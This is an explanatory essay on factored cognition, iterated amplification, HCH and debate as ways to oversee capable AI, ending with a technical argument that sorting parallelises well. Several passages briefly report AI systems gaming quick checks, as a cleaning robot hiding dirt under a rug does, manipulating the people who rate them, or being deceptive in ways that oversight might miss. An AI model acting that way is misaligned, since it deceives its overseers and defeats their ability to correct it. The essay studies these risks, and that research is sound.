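# Factored cognition and the assumption that complex tasks split into parallel subtasks

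## What is factored cognition, and why would oversight depend on it?

Factored cognition is the idea that hard thinking can be split into many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by a worker (a person or an AI model) who sees little of the whole. Andreas Stuhlmüller's research non-profit, Ought, set out the idea in 2018, building on work by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who was looking for a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for any person to judge. Several proposals for supervising highly capable AI systems depend on factored cognition. A common objection is that some tasks are serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the step before. Sorting a list splits well, though it can look serial, because workers can sort separate parts of the list at the same time and then merge the results.

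### Where training feedback comes from

Training a machine-learning system requires a training signal, which is feedback on how well it did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In a game of Go, a program can work out who won. For recognising images or driving, a person can supply the right answers or judge the performance. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these jobs or understand enough of the situation to tell good work from bad. Waiting for the results would work in principle, but it takes about ten years to find out whether a transit system was well designed.

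In practice, developers often train a system to optimize a measure that tends to correlate with what they want. Christiano and colleagues warn that if the measure is user satisfaction, the system may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the people who rate it.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, but the term has shifted in meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used it for cases where supervisors have too little time to evaluate a system's work fully. In its example, a user could reliably judge an office-cleaning robot's work after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which it can pass by sweeping the mess under a rug. By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the supervisor's time to the supervisor's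 ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. This is harder because a few more hours of inspection do little to help a supervisor who cannot follow the work.

One response is to split the work. A city official who cannot judge a whole transit plan may still be able to judge an estimate of how many people use one bus route, and could perhaps combine enough such judgements into a verdict on the plan. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes Christiano's method as splitting a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. The approach is still more a research programme than a practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) lists task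 decomposition as a core strategy for scalable oversight but says that such frameworks have had limited empirical validation. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### A person with a hundred copies

Ought was a small organisation with close ties to Christiano, who gave it a grant. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker he advised, separately recommended $525,000 for it. Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, defines factored cognition as mechanisms that break sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", and introduces it with a thought experiment.

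Suppose a person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question. They could answer many questions that take some research, calculation and weighing of considerations, but not one about spontaneously broken supersymmetry if they had never heard of that field of physics. Now suppose the person has 100 assistants, each a copy of them, equally able and motivated. Each assistant also has 15 minutes to think, but runs so fast that its answer comes back immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. Each assistant could then have 100 assistants of its own, and so on.

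With one level of assistants, the total labour is 101 quarter-hours, or about 25 hours. With two levels it is 10,101 quarter-hours, which is more than a year of full-time work, and with three it is more than a century. Yet nobody in the tree thinks for longer than 15 minutes. What could such a tree do, and which tasks would it fail at however large it grew?

### How a tree of workers answers a question

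In the version that Stuhlmüller presented in talks in April and May 2018, the basic unit is a workspace, which holds one question. One worker has a short time to make progress on the question, and can either reply or ask a subquestion. A subquestion opens a new workspace for a different worker, who sees only the subquestion, not the original question or the reasons for asking. The answer then appears in the workspace where the subquestion was asked, and work there continues. In principle, a new worker could take over at this point, because the workspace contains, in writing, everything relevant to the next action.

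Each workspace also has a budget, which the worker divides among its subquestions. For example, a worker with a budget of 60 who assigns 40 to one subquestion has 20 left for the rest. A worker with no budget has to answer alone, so the budget limits the size of the tree.

Suppose, for example, that workers can add, and can multiply single digits and round numbers, but cannot compute 47 × 36 in one step.

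```
47 × 36 = ?          1410 + 282 = 1692
├── 47 × 30 = ?      1200 + 210 = 1410
│   ├── 40 × 30 = ?  1200
│   └── 7 × 30 = ?   210
└── 47 × 6 = ?       240 + 42 = 282
    ├── 40 × 6 = ?   240
    └── 7 × 6 = ?    42
```

This example has seven workspaces. The worker who computes 7 × 30 does not know that the original problem is 47 × 36, and does not need to. Workers could compute the four products at the bottom at the same time, but each addition has to wait for the two answers below it.

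An arithmetic question fits on one line, but a question about a novel is far longer if the worker has to send the novel with it. Ought's solution was the pointer, a short label that stands for a piece of data and that a worker can open if needed. A worker can ask "Why did the protagonist crash the car in #1?" without having read any of #1. The next worker might open #1 just far enough to find a list of chapters, then ask of each chapter, again by pointer, whether a car crash happens in it. Answers can contain pointers too, so a tree could return a long essay that no single worker had read in full.

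Pointers can also refer to workers. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker can send a follow-up message to another worker as that worker was at an earlier point in a conversation, and can do so as often as needed. Software can do this by saving a state and reloading it. Experiments with people can only approximate it, because a person cannot return to an earlier state of knowledge.

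With subquestions and pointers, workers can carry out any algorithm, for example by acting out an interpreter for a programming language, one small step per workspace. Stuhlmüller concluded from this only that a tree can always run the program that solves a problem if somebody has the program. A tree fails when workers with only minutes each cannot come up with the program together.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

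A three-level tree with 100 assistants per worker is impractical because it needs about a million people. Christiano's solution is to alternate two steps, amplification and distillation. Amplification makes a question-answerer stronger by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of itself or to a model. Distillation trains a faster model to give the amplified system's answers directly. The new model then replaces the assistants, and the two steps repeat.

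Christiano and colleagues write H for a human expert, X for the model in training and Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for H working with copies of X. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help answer it. X answers with A₁. After seeing A₁, H asks Q₂, and after a fixed number k of subquestions, H writes the final answer A. X then trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to produce A from Q without subquestions. To save the expert's time, another model, H′, learns to imitate H's subquestions and final answers, and generates the training pairs in H's place.

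At the start, X answers at random and H is in effect working alone, so X can learn to answer only the questions H can answer unaided. Once X has learned those, H can use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) always stays slightly more capable than X, and X keeps learning from it.

Distillation greatly reduces the work required. A tree of people with k subquestions per worker and n levels of assistants needs 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ workers. With distillation, each training answer in any round needs only one person (or H′) to coordinate and k calls to the model. Suppose that the model A₀ imitates H alone, A₁ imitates H with access to A₀, and so on up to Aₙ. If every imitation is faithful, Aₙ gives the same answers as the whole tree would.

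That condition is demanding. Stuhlmüller said in 2018 that distillation in rich domains would need much better machine learning than existed then, and that even with such improvements it would almost certainly not work in some domains. Christiano and colleagues had tried the method only on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human.

X learns only from questions and final answers, and training discards the tree. For a question that an expert can answer in an afternoon, the expert's own answer would therefore serve just as well as a training target. Splitting the question is useful when no expert can answer it, because the assembled answer is then the only target available. X need not follow the tree's steps. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, and they consider this an advantage, since solving the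 parts of an interesting problem separately can be very inefficient.

In January 2016, Christiano had named the ideal end point of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that gives exactly the answers this person would give if they had the machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, without end. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the same idea as a fixed point. Amp(M) is a human who answers questions with access to a model M, and M is continually trained to imitate Amp(M). In the limit, M equals Amp(M), and that M is HCH. Reaching this limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so HCH is useful mainly for reasoning about what the method aims at.

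HCH is also well defined only if the people in the tree break questions into smaller ones, until someone can answer them without help. If each person passed the question on unchanged, nobody would ever work on it, and any answer would fit the definition, because the only requirement would be that the machine's answer equal itself.

### Why keep the work short and isolated?

Short, isolated tasks are an awkward way for people to think, but Ought wanted them because it hoped to use machine learning to help with deliberation. A model can learn deliberation only from examples, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to record people deliberating through explicit actions in narrow contexts. It is feasible to collect thousands of records of a person working for fifteen minutes, but not thousands that each cover ten years.

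Isolation also makes the record of the work more complete. A person who spends a month on a problem builds up hunches and half-remembered reading that they never write down, and anyone who sees only the final report has to guess what produced it. In a tree of workspaces, information moves between pieces of work only as messages, so no hidden state builds up. A supervisor can open any workspace and check whether its answer follows from what the worker was given. Ought also expected short messages to eliminate a class of security weaknesses.

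Ought's September 2022 tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, the task is broken into reasoning steps that people can understand, and developers supervise those steps. At the other end, developers optimise the system end to end and supervise only the final result. Factored cognition belongs at the first end, and the tutorial treats it as a prerequisite for making a language model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise.

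Distillation loses much of this oversight. A supervisor who has read every workspace has inspected the training data, but the trained model may reach its answers in a completely different way. Hubinger therefore pairs amplification with a separate check, in which a human with access to an earlier version of the model examines the new one for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour. Whether this check would catch a deceptive model depends on tools for looking inside models, which splitting tasks does not provide.

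### The factored cognition hypothesis

All of this assumes that trees of short tasks can do the work. The factored cognition hypothesis, as first stated informally, holds that any task can be carried out by repeatedly splitting it into subtasks until each is small enough for a person to do. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) identifies two assumptions behind this. The first is that a person given a piece of the task can identify its smaller components, and the second is that a person can do very small instances of the task. For defending a computer network, the components might be attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. A very small instance would be deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

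The hypothesis is about capability, meaning how good the answers at the top of the tree can get. It leaves open whether the resulting system pursues the aims its designers intended. Hubinger treats these questions separately. Whether HCH is safe depends on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow, while whether it is powerful enough depends on whether people can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones. A tree could be highly capable but follow a harmful policy, or consist of careful, well-meaning workers and be useless for research.

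The second failure would also matter for safety. If systems built from short tasks perform much worse than systems trained in other ways, developers will have a strong incentive to use the better systems, and supervisors will again have to judge work they cannot follow.

It was unclear from the start whether some kinds of thinking could be broken into subtasks. Hubinger mentions flashes of insight, which a tree of people might not be able to reproduce. Stuhlmüller's hard case was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has usually spent weeks on easier problems, building up concepts and a feel for the subject. Workers with 15 minutes each would have to replace that experience with something written down, and Stuhlmüller was not sure how. There was not yet evidence to settle the question. In July 2018, Ought (2018) reported that it had built two prototypes,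 Mosaic and Patchwork, for creating trees of questions and answers, but had run only informal experiments with a single user.

The key assumption Christiano and colleagues make is much weaker than the hypothesis. They assume that a human can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy. If ten copies do 10 per cent better, X can learn from them, even if the copies run one after another. This is enough to keep training going, but it doesn't show that a tree can handle any task, because the gains can shrink. If the first round improves the model by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on by halves, the model keeps improving but never gets more than about 21 per cent above where it began.

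## What exactly is assumed: splitting, independence or parallel work?

The factored cognition hypothesis combines several conditions that a task must meet for a tree of workers to do it, and a task can meet some but not others. It must be possible to divide the task into short pieces, each of which makes sense to a worker who has seen nothing else. In Ought's scheme, the workers must also find this division themselves. The answers must fit back together without losing anything important. Many people also assume that the workers can do the pieces at the same time.

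| Claim about the task | A case where it holds | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| It splits into short pieces | Multiplying long numbers | A judgement that depends on hours of uninterrupted listening |
| The pieces are self-contained | Computing 7 × 30 | Checking line 40 of a proof without the definitions on line 3 |
| Workers can do the pieces at the same time | Rating fifty neighbourhoods for safety and price | Keeping a running total |
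| Workers can find the cut themselves | Long multiplication, which schools teach | Proving that there are infinitely many primes, for someone new to the proof |
| The answers recombine without loss | Adding subtotals | Summarising a novel from summaries of its pages |

Tasks that can't be cut into short pieces are rarer than they look, because a worker can usually hand over a half-finished job with notes. Such a task must contain a long step that can't be interrupted. For example, a person might listen to a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and then answer yes or no by a gut rule that nobody can put into words. A worker with 15 minutes can hear only 900 digits. If the string has 1,000, no number of these workers can answer, because none of them hears all of it and their notes can't convey the digits' effect on the listener. Learning a concept through weeks of exercises, as in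 Stuhlmüller's textbook problem, may be a real case.

Self-containment is more a matter of degree. A worker who receives the line "so y = ab" cannot judge it without knowing what y, a and b stand for, and explaining that may mean sending most of the proof. In the essay sequence *Factored Cognition*, Rafael Harth tried to define what makes something a subproblem and not just a part of a large problem. Harth's answer was roughly that a good split hides complexity, so that whoever uses an answer can ignore how somebody else got it.

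### A list added up one number at a time

An example in Ought's 2018 talks shows that splitting a task does not make it parallel. The task is to add up a linked list, in which each entry holds a number and a pointer to the rest of the list. A worker opens the first entry, asks another worker for the sum of the rest, and adds the first number to that sum.

```
sum of (3, 8, 5, 2) = ?      3 + 15 = 18
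└── sum of (8, 5, 2) = ?     8 + 7 = 15
    └── sum of (5, 2) = ?    5 + 2 = 7
        └── sum of (2) = ?   2
```

Adding a list of numbers by keeping a running total splits into small, self-contained additions. It is obvious where to split the task, and the answers combine exactly. But no two additions can happen at the same time, because each needs the total from the one before. With a thousand numbers, this method needs 999 additions, one after another.

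The chain here comes from the method, not the task. If workers could access any part of the list directly, they could add the numbers in pairs, then add those totals in pairs, and so on. That still takes 999 additions, but only ten rounds. The distinction between a serial task and a serial method also matters for the sorting example.

### Delegating and passing notes

Ought's taxonomy of amplification methods describes two basic ways to combine short pieces of work. In iteration, workers take turns on the same task, and each leaves notes for the next. In recursion, a worker delegates subquestions to others, who can delegate in turn.

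The taxonomy writes H for a worker with 15 minutes, x for the task and f(x, n) for a procedure that may call H at most n times. Iteration with three calls is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

which reads from the inside out. The first worker sees the task, a blank starting point and the fact that two calls remain. The next sees the task, the first worker's notes and the fact that one call remains, and the last writes the answer. Recursion is

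f(x, n) = H(x, H<sub>limit n</sub>)

where the worker at the top can call other workers, who can call others, up to n calls in total. Without the limit, this is HCH.

Iteration is always serial, because each worker needs the previous worker's notes to start. A million 15-minute turns without a break would take about 28 years. Recursion allows parallel work but doesn't require it, as the linked list shows. Even in a wide tree, some questions can't be asked until others are answered. In the taxonomy's example, a worker who has to compute 351 × 5019 first asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, and needs both answers before asking "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?"

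The two methods also overlap more than the formulas suggest. Ought assumes that every subquestion is answered instantly, since otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the top worker's 15 minutes. Because real people take time to reply, Ought's preferred solution was to stop the clock while a worker waits, then give the workspace to somebody else. The manager is then a series of people reading one another's notes, as in a later relay experiment with programmers.

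### How parallel work entered the definition

Ought's phrase "many small and mostly independent tasks" is ambiguous. "Independent" could mean that a worker doesn't need to know about the larger task, or that a worker doesn't need to wait for anyone else's answer. Ought seems to have meant mainly the first. Its central question was whether people "who don't know the big picture" can solve hard problems through "small and mostly context-free contributions".

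Ought's taxonomy discusses parallel work under the heading "Out of scope", along with other matters that affect the cost and speed of a real system but not what the system could achieve in theory. The taxonomy advises parallelizing "where possible" so that jobs needing many hours of human work finish sooner. Four years later, *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) similarly taught readers to call language models in parallel to run decompositions quickly.

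The stronger reading appeared in 2023. Segerie (2023), in *AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes from an AI safety course in Paris, gave several personal reasons to doubt that people could do arbitrary tasks by splitting them up. One was that some tasks are "intrinsically serial, and not parallelizable". For example, sorting a list of n items takes at least log(n) serial steps. Later that year, a survey of alignment research cited this remark and listed "Tasks can be parallelized" among the foundational assumptions of scalable oversight. The survey also made parallel work part of the hypothesis itself, by defining factored cognition so that subtasks are "processed simultaneously".

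The survey contrasted factored cognition with process supervision, in which developers give a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. According to the survey, process supervision deals with sequential steps and factored cognition with simultaneous ones. This distinction does not fit Ought's usage, in which supervising reasoning steps requires factored cognition. Ought's recipes, which are programs that describe how to break down a task, can also have steps that depend on each other.

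A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates decomposition with a medical research tool. One model finds relevant studies, another extracts and summarises the findings, and a team of experts then reviews the summaries. Perhaps unintentionally, this is another example of work that is split but sequential, since each stage waits for the one before.

Showing that a task is serial refutes "Tasks can be parallelized" for that task. Short-term workers may still be able to do it, but hiring more of them may not make it faster.

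### Running a program and finding one

Ought's argument that a tree can run any algorithm depends on a serial chain of workers. One version uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. The machine reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape, following a fixed table of rules. Ought represents the tape as a list in which each entry points to its neighbours. A worker looks up the rule for the current symbol and machine state, changes the symbol if the rule requires it, and passes the new state and position to the next worker.

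Each piece is short and self-contained, but the pieces must be done one at a time. This argument is still about factored cognition, so factored cognition does not require simultaneous work.

The argument also doesn't account for running time. Ought was willing to accept trees that would take exponential time because it planned to use distillation instead of running the whole tree. The argument is of little help to a supervisor either, because workers could apply every rule correctly while the program as a whole did something harmful, and nobody looking at a single step would notice.

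The problem Stuhlmüller pointed to, coming up with the program, remains. Ought proposed giving this task to the tree as well. A worker facing problem #1 can ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and get back a pointer, #2, to an approach, then ask for the result of applying #2 to #1. With a larger budget for the question about approaches, workers might find a completely different way to split the problem. They can also ask how best to look for approaches.

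This may work only if the workers are good enough to begin with. Segerie describes a possible "threshold of universality", a level of ability above which enough workers could do any task by amplification, and suggests it might lie somewhere between the median human and Einstein. To support the idea that humans are above it, Segerie points out that humanity reached the Moon, which no individual could have done alone. As evidence that some workers are below it, Segerie suggests that GPT-2, an early language model, would probably not beat its much larger successor GPT-3 even with the best step-by-step prompting.

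The Moon landing is weak evidence for trees of 15-minute workers. The engineers had years of training and spent years on the same components, so the programme shows what long-term specialists can do together. Segerie's main example against factored cognition is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs who had help from strong players. But everyone on the team could see the whole board and the team voted on its moves, so the game tested whether pooling opinions, rather than splitting a problem, can match one expert.

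Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though humans fundamentally can't understand it. The essay proposes a property called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A tree without it could be supervising a model that has relevant information the tree has no way to find.

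### Explanations that exist and explanations that workers can find

Harth made the hypothesis precise by replacing tasks with statements. An explanation of a statement s consists of other statements s₁, …, sₙ and the further statement that together they imply s. For "47 × 36 = 1692", the explanation could be "47 × 30 = 1410", "47 × 6 = 282", and the statement that these two imply the result. Anyone who disputes s must therefore dispute either one of s₁, …, sₙ or the statement that they imply s.

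Each statement also has a difficulty, which measures how hard it is for a particular person to verify. If a statement is too difficult, somebody can explain it, then explain the difficult parts of the explanation, and so on. The result is a tree whose end points should be easy enough for the person to check. The definition specifies which statements support which, but not whether people work on them one at a time or in parallel.

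Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Applied to debate, the hypothesis is that every correct answer has such a tree, with end points the judge can verify. In Harth's idealised debate, one system gives an answer with an explanation, and the other picks a statement to challenge. This continues until the first system stops and the judge tries to verify the last challenged statement. Because the debaters can search through every possible explanation, the hypothesis only requires that a good one exists.

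HCH also has to find the explanation. A student who has never seen a proof that there are infinitely many primes may not think to ask whether any finite set of primes can be used to construct a new prime. Once the student asks this, the proof is short. The formal model allows much worse cases. Suppose a statement has a million possible explanations, only one of them easy to verify, and a worker can examine 100 chosen at random. The chance of finding the easy one is 1 in 10,000.

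More workers could divide up the search, and a tree could in principle be enormous. If every worker has two assistants, a tree with 99 levels below the top contains about 10³⁰ workers. With perfect distillation, 99 rounds of training would be enough to imitate it. Harth leaves brute-force search out of the assessment. Such a search also raises a safety concern, because workers who go through every possible argument will come across false ones that are very persuasive.

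Without brute force, finding a good way to split a task may itself be serial work. Harth argues that people usually discover the right question by trying to answer worse ones. In Harth's simple model, each answered question adds a fixed fraction c to the progress so far, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. If c is 10 per cent, a worker with time for 30 questions multiplies their progress by about 17. Someone who thinks for a century might answer a million questions, and even if each added only 0.01 per cent, their progress would grow by a factor of more than 10⁴³. Harth offers the model only as an approximation, but it explains why one long train of thought could achieve more than many short ones. Harth tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent, and that debate had better prospects because the debaters could supply good questions from the start.

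Passing a workspace from one worker to another would allow more rounds of asking and answering, but workers could then pass on what they had learned only through written notes. Harth calls this the translation problem, and it affects answers as well as notes. A group of workers might spend 1,000 hours on a subquestion and discover something more important than the answer. If they send back only the answer, the person who asked won't learn about the discovery.

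The same kind of loss can happen when workers summarise a book. OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries until it had covered the whole book. Segerie reports that most of the results were good but that the method may miss the high-level plot. A detail on page 12 that matters only on page 300 can look trivial to whoever summarises page 12, and if they leave it out, the workers who summarise the summaries can't restore it.

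## Is sorting a task that resists decomposition?

Sorting avoids most of the problems that arise when workers summarise a novel in pieces. A worker can sort half a list without knowing what the list is for, and merging the halves loses nothing. If sorting is a counterexample, it must be because workers can't work on the pieces at the same time.

Segerie's objection in *AGISF Week 4*, that sorting takes at least log(n) serial steps, rests on this point. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey that took up the objection, concludes that sorting algorithms "cannot be fully decomposed into parallel parts". Neither source defines a step, and the bound depends on what one step can do. The size of log(n) also matters. The base-2 logarithm, log₂ n, is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1, which is 3 for eight items and 20 for about a million (1,048,576).

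### Total work and serial depth

Two quantities describe how well a computation can be split among many workers. Total work, W, is the number of steps all the workers take combined. Serial depth, D, is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Adding 1,000 numbers in pairs instead of keeping a running total leaves W at 999 but cuts D from 999 to ten.

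If each step takes one round, the number of rounds T that p workers need lies between two limits:

max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ W/p + D

The lower limit holds because p workers can do at most p steps per round, and no number of workers can shorten the longest chain. The upper limit comes from arranging the steps in D levels, so that each step needs results only from earlier levels. A level with w steps takes fewer than w/p + 1 rounds, so all D levels together take fewer than W/p + D. For example, 100 workers who add 1,000 numbers in pairs need 17 rounds, which is between the limits of 10 and about 20.

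The ratio W/D is therefore the largest speed-up that extra workers can bring. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) measures a similar ratio for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, dividing the total number of steps in all subtasks by the number on the longest chain. The ratio was about 2.2 for tasks that split well, such as searching several online shops, and about 1.1 for serial tasks, where extra workers hardly helped.

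### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose each step can combine only two items. After one round, a result can depend on at most two of the original items, after two rounds on four, and after d rounds on 2ᵈ. The first item in a sorted list depends on all n items, because any of them might be the smallest. So 2ᵈ must be at least n, and d must be at least log₂ n.

This argument applies to any result that depends on all n inputs, such as a sum or the outcome of an election. If it showed that sorting resists decomposition, it would also show that counting votes does, but officials routinely split that work between polling stations.

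The argument also assumes that a step handles a fixed number of items. If a step can handle k items, the bound falls to logₖ n. *Constant-Depth Sorting Networks* (Dobrokhotova-Maikova, Kozachinskiy and Podolskii) explains that with fewer layers, some outputs would have no connection to some inputs. In Ought's thought experiment, a person can combine answers from 100 assistants, so the bound for a million items is three levels. If the number of items a step can handle grows with the list, the bound can disappear.

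When each item can take part in only one comparison per round, log₂ n is too low. The items can start in n! different orders, and a comparison can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so sorting takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, or about n log₂ n − 1.44n. A round has room for only n/2 comparisons, so sorting needs at least 2 log₂ n − 2.9 rounds, or 38 for a million items. For methods that fix all their comparisons in advance, the best proven lower bound is about 3.27 log₂ n, or roughly 65 rounds for a million items. The objection could therefore have used a larger number, though it would still be tiny compared with a million.

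### Eight items, sorted three ways

Merge sort starts with single items and merges them into longer and longer sorted lists. To merge two lists, a worker compares their first items, moves the smaller one to the end of a new list, and repeats. Sorting eight items requires four merges of single items with one comparison each, two merges of pairs with at most three each, and one merge of two lists of four with at most seven. The total is at most 17 comparisons, and no method that compares two items at a time can guarantee fewer than 16.

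A single worker needs up to 17 rounds. Running separate merges at the same time reduces this to 1 + 3 + 7 = 11. More workers would not reduce it further, because each comparison in a merge depends on the one before. This dependence comes from the method of merging, so it does not show that sorting itself is serial.

Kenneth Batcher published a better method for parallel work in 1968. It is a sorting network, a fixed schedule of comparators. Each comparator compares the entries at two positions in the list and swaps them if they are out of order. Course notes from MIT call such a method non-adaptive because the choice of what to compare never depends on earlier results. To merge two sorted lists, Batcher's method merges the entries in odd positions and, at the same time, the entries in even positions, splitting each of these smaller merges in the same way. One round of comparisons between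 neighbours then completes the merge.

```
         positions compared       list afterwards
start                             6 3 8 1 7 2 5 4
round 1  1-2  3-4  5-6  7-8       3 6 1 8 2 7 4 5
round 2  1-3  2-4  5-7  6-8       1 6 3 8 2 5 4 7
round 3  2-3  6-7                 1 3 6 8 2 4 5 7
round 4  1-5  2-6  3-7  4-8       1 3 5 7 2 4 6 8
round 5  3-5  4-6                 1 3 2 4 5 7 6 8
round 6  2-3  4-5  6-7            1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
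```

After round 3 each half of the list is in order, and rounds 4 to 6 merge the halves, taking three rounds instead of seven. The whole network makes 19 comparisons, two more than merge sort's maximum, but finishes in six rounds. Each worker also needs only the two numbers being compared. In round 5, for example, the worker who compares positions 3 and 5 sees just a 5 and a 2.

More workers can compare all 28 pairs in a single round. Each item's place then follows from how many other items it is larger than. The 6 is larger than five other numbers, so it belongs in sixth place. If counting the results takes no extra rounds, one round is enough. If a step can add only two numbers, counting an item's seven results takes three more rounds, for a total of four. This method needs several copies of each item, because each takes part in seven comparisons at once.

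### From eight items to a million

The differences are much larger for a list of 1,048,576 items. In the table, the number of rounds for comparing all pairs includes the rounds needed to add up the wins, two numbers at a time.

| Method | Comparisons, 8 items | Rounds, 8 items | Comparisons, about a million items | Rounds, about a million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort, one worker | 17 | 17 | 20 million | 20 million |
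| Merge sort, separate merges at the same time | 17 | 11 | 20 million | 2.1 million |
| Batcher's network | 19 | 6 | 101 million | 210 |
| Comparing all pairs | 28 | 4 | 550 billion | 21 |

Batcher's network merges single items in one round, pairs in two, lists of four in three, and so on, so sorting a million items takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 rounds. If a comparison takes five seconds, one worker using merge sort would need more than three years without a break. Running separate merges at the same time would reduce this to about four months. Half a million workers following Batcher's schedule would finish in under 18 minutes. The network averages about 480,000 comparisons per round, which is its ratio of total work to depth.

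The depth of Batcher's network grows with the square of log n. Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi (1983), in *Sorting in c log n parallel steps*, showed that a network can sort with depth proportional to log n and at most n/2 comparisons per round. Their method moves items down a binary tree, starting with all of them at the top. At each branching point, a few rounds of comparisons send most of the smaller items one way and most of the larger ones the other. Some items go the wrong way, so the method also moves a few back up to be divided again. After a number of cycles proportional to log n, every item has reached its place at the bottom.

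This result settled how fast the depth has to grow, but it has little practical use. *Towards Simpler Sorting Networks and Monotone Circuits for Majority* (Dobrokhotova-Maikova, Kozachinskiy and Podolskii, 2024) gives the constant in front of log n as above 1,000, even after later simplifications. With a constant of 1,000, the network would need fewer rounds than Batcher's only for lists with more than 2¹⁹⁹⁹ items, a number about 600 digits long.

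Cole's *Parallel Merge Sort* gives a more practical way to make the depth proportional to log n. The method uses n processors that share a memory, and it starts each level of merging before the previous level has finished. Each group of processors passes increasingly large sorted samples of its items up to the next level, which merges them as they arrive. The earlier merge shows roughly where each new item belongs, leaving at most three items to check it against, so each update takes constant time.

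The whole sort takes 3 log₂ n stages, or 60 for a million items. Each stage can involve up to four comparisons in a row, so at this size the method has no clear advantage over Batcher's 210 rounds. But it needs only about half as many comparisons, and its depth grows more slowly as the list gets longer.

### Allowing more in each round

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a model that counts only rounds of comparisons, ignoring communication and the work of inferring what the results imply. *A Survey of Constant Time Parallel Sorting*, by Gasarch, Golub and Kruskal, reviews what is possible in this model. Sorting in one round requires comparing every pair, because if two items end up next to each other in the sorted order, only a direct comparison can show which comes first.

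Sorting in two rounds takes far fewer comparisons than sorting in one. In the first round, workers compare a carefully chosen set of pairs, then infer all they can from the results. For example, if a is smaller than b and b is smaller than c, nobody has to compare a with c. In the second round, workers compare the pairs that are still undecided. For n items, the number of comparisons grows roughly as n^(3/2) with two rounds and roughly as n^(1 + 1/k) with k rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. So, given enough workers, a list of any length can be sorted in any fixed number of rounds.

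Valiant's model leaves out counting the wins, but circuits can also do this in a number of layers that does not grow with the number of items, if their gates are powerful enough. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1, however many inputs it has. A circuit can compare all pairs, count each item's wins with threshold gates, and put the item with no wins first, the item with one win second, and so on.

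*Constant Depth Reducibility* (Chandra, Stockmeyer and Vishkin, 1984) studies circuits of constant depth whose gates can take any number of inputs but compute only AND, OR and NOT. Hajnal and colleagues (1993) cite proofs that such circuits need more than polynomially many gates to tell whether most of their inputs are 1. Sorting therefore also needs more than polynomially many gates, because the middle of a sorted list of zeros and ones shows which is more common.

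Human workers can't count a million wins in one step, but they can usually sort more than two items at a time. Suppose each can sort 100 cards in 15 minutes. Dobrokhotova-Maikova and colleagues describe a network by Parker and Parberry that sorts n items in at most 4(logₖ n)² rounds when each worker sorts k items and n is a power of k. For a million cards, this is at most 36 rounds, or nine hours, with 10,000 workers per round. Dobrokhotova-Maikova and colleagues' own lower bound implies that any such network needs at least five rounds for that many cards.

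Ordinary merge sort would not suit these workers, because one of them would have to merge the whole list in the final step. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (2025) avoids this by dividing large merges among several workers. In each round, a supervisor assigns each ready task to a randomly chosen worker. With m items and n initial pieces, honest workers almost never have to merge more than (m/n) log n items at once, up to a constant factor. The total work still grows as m log m, as in ordinary merge sort.

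### What remains of the objection

The log(n) bound is correct if each step handles a fixed number of items. In that case, one round isn't enough to sort an arbitrarily long list, however many workers there are, and in that sense the survey is right that sorting can't be "fully" parallel. But doubling the length of the list adds only one round to the bound. Sorting is a standard example of a task that parallelises well, unlike tasks that researchers believe are inherently serial.

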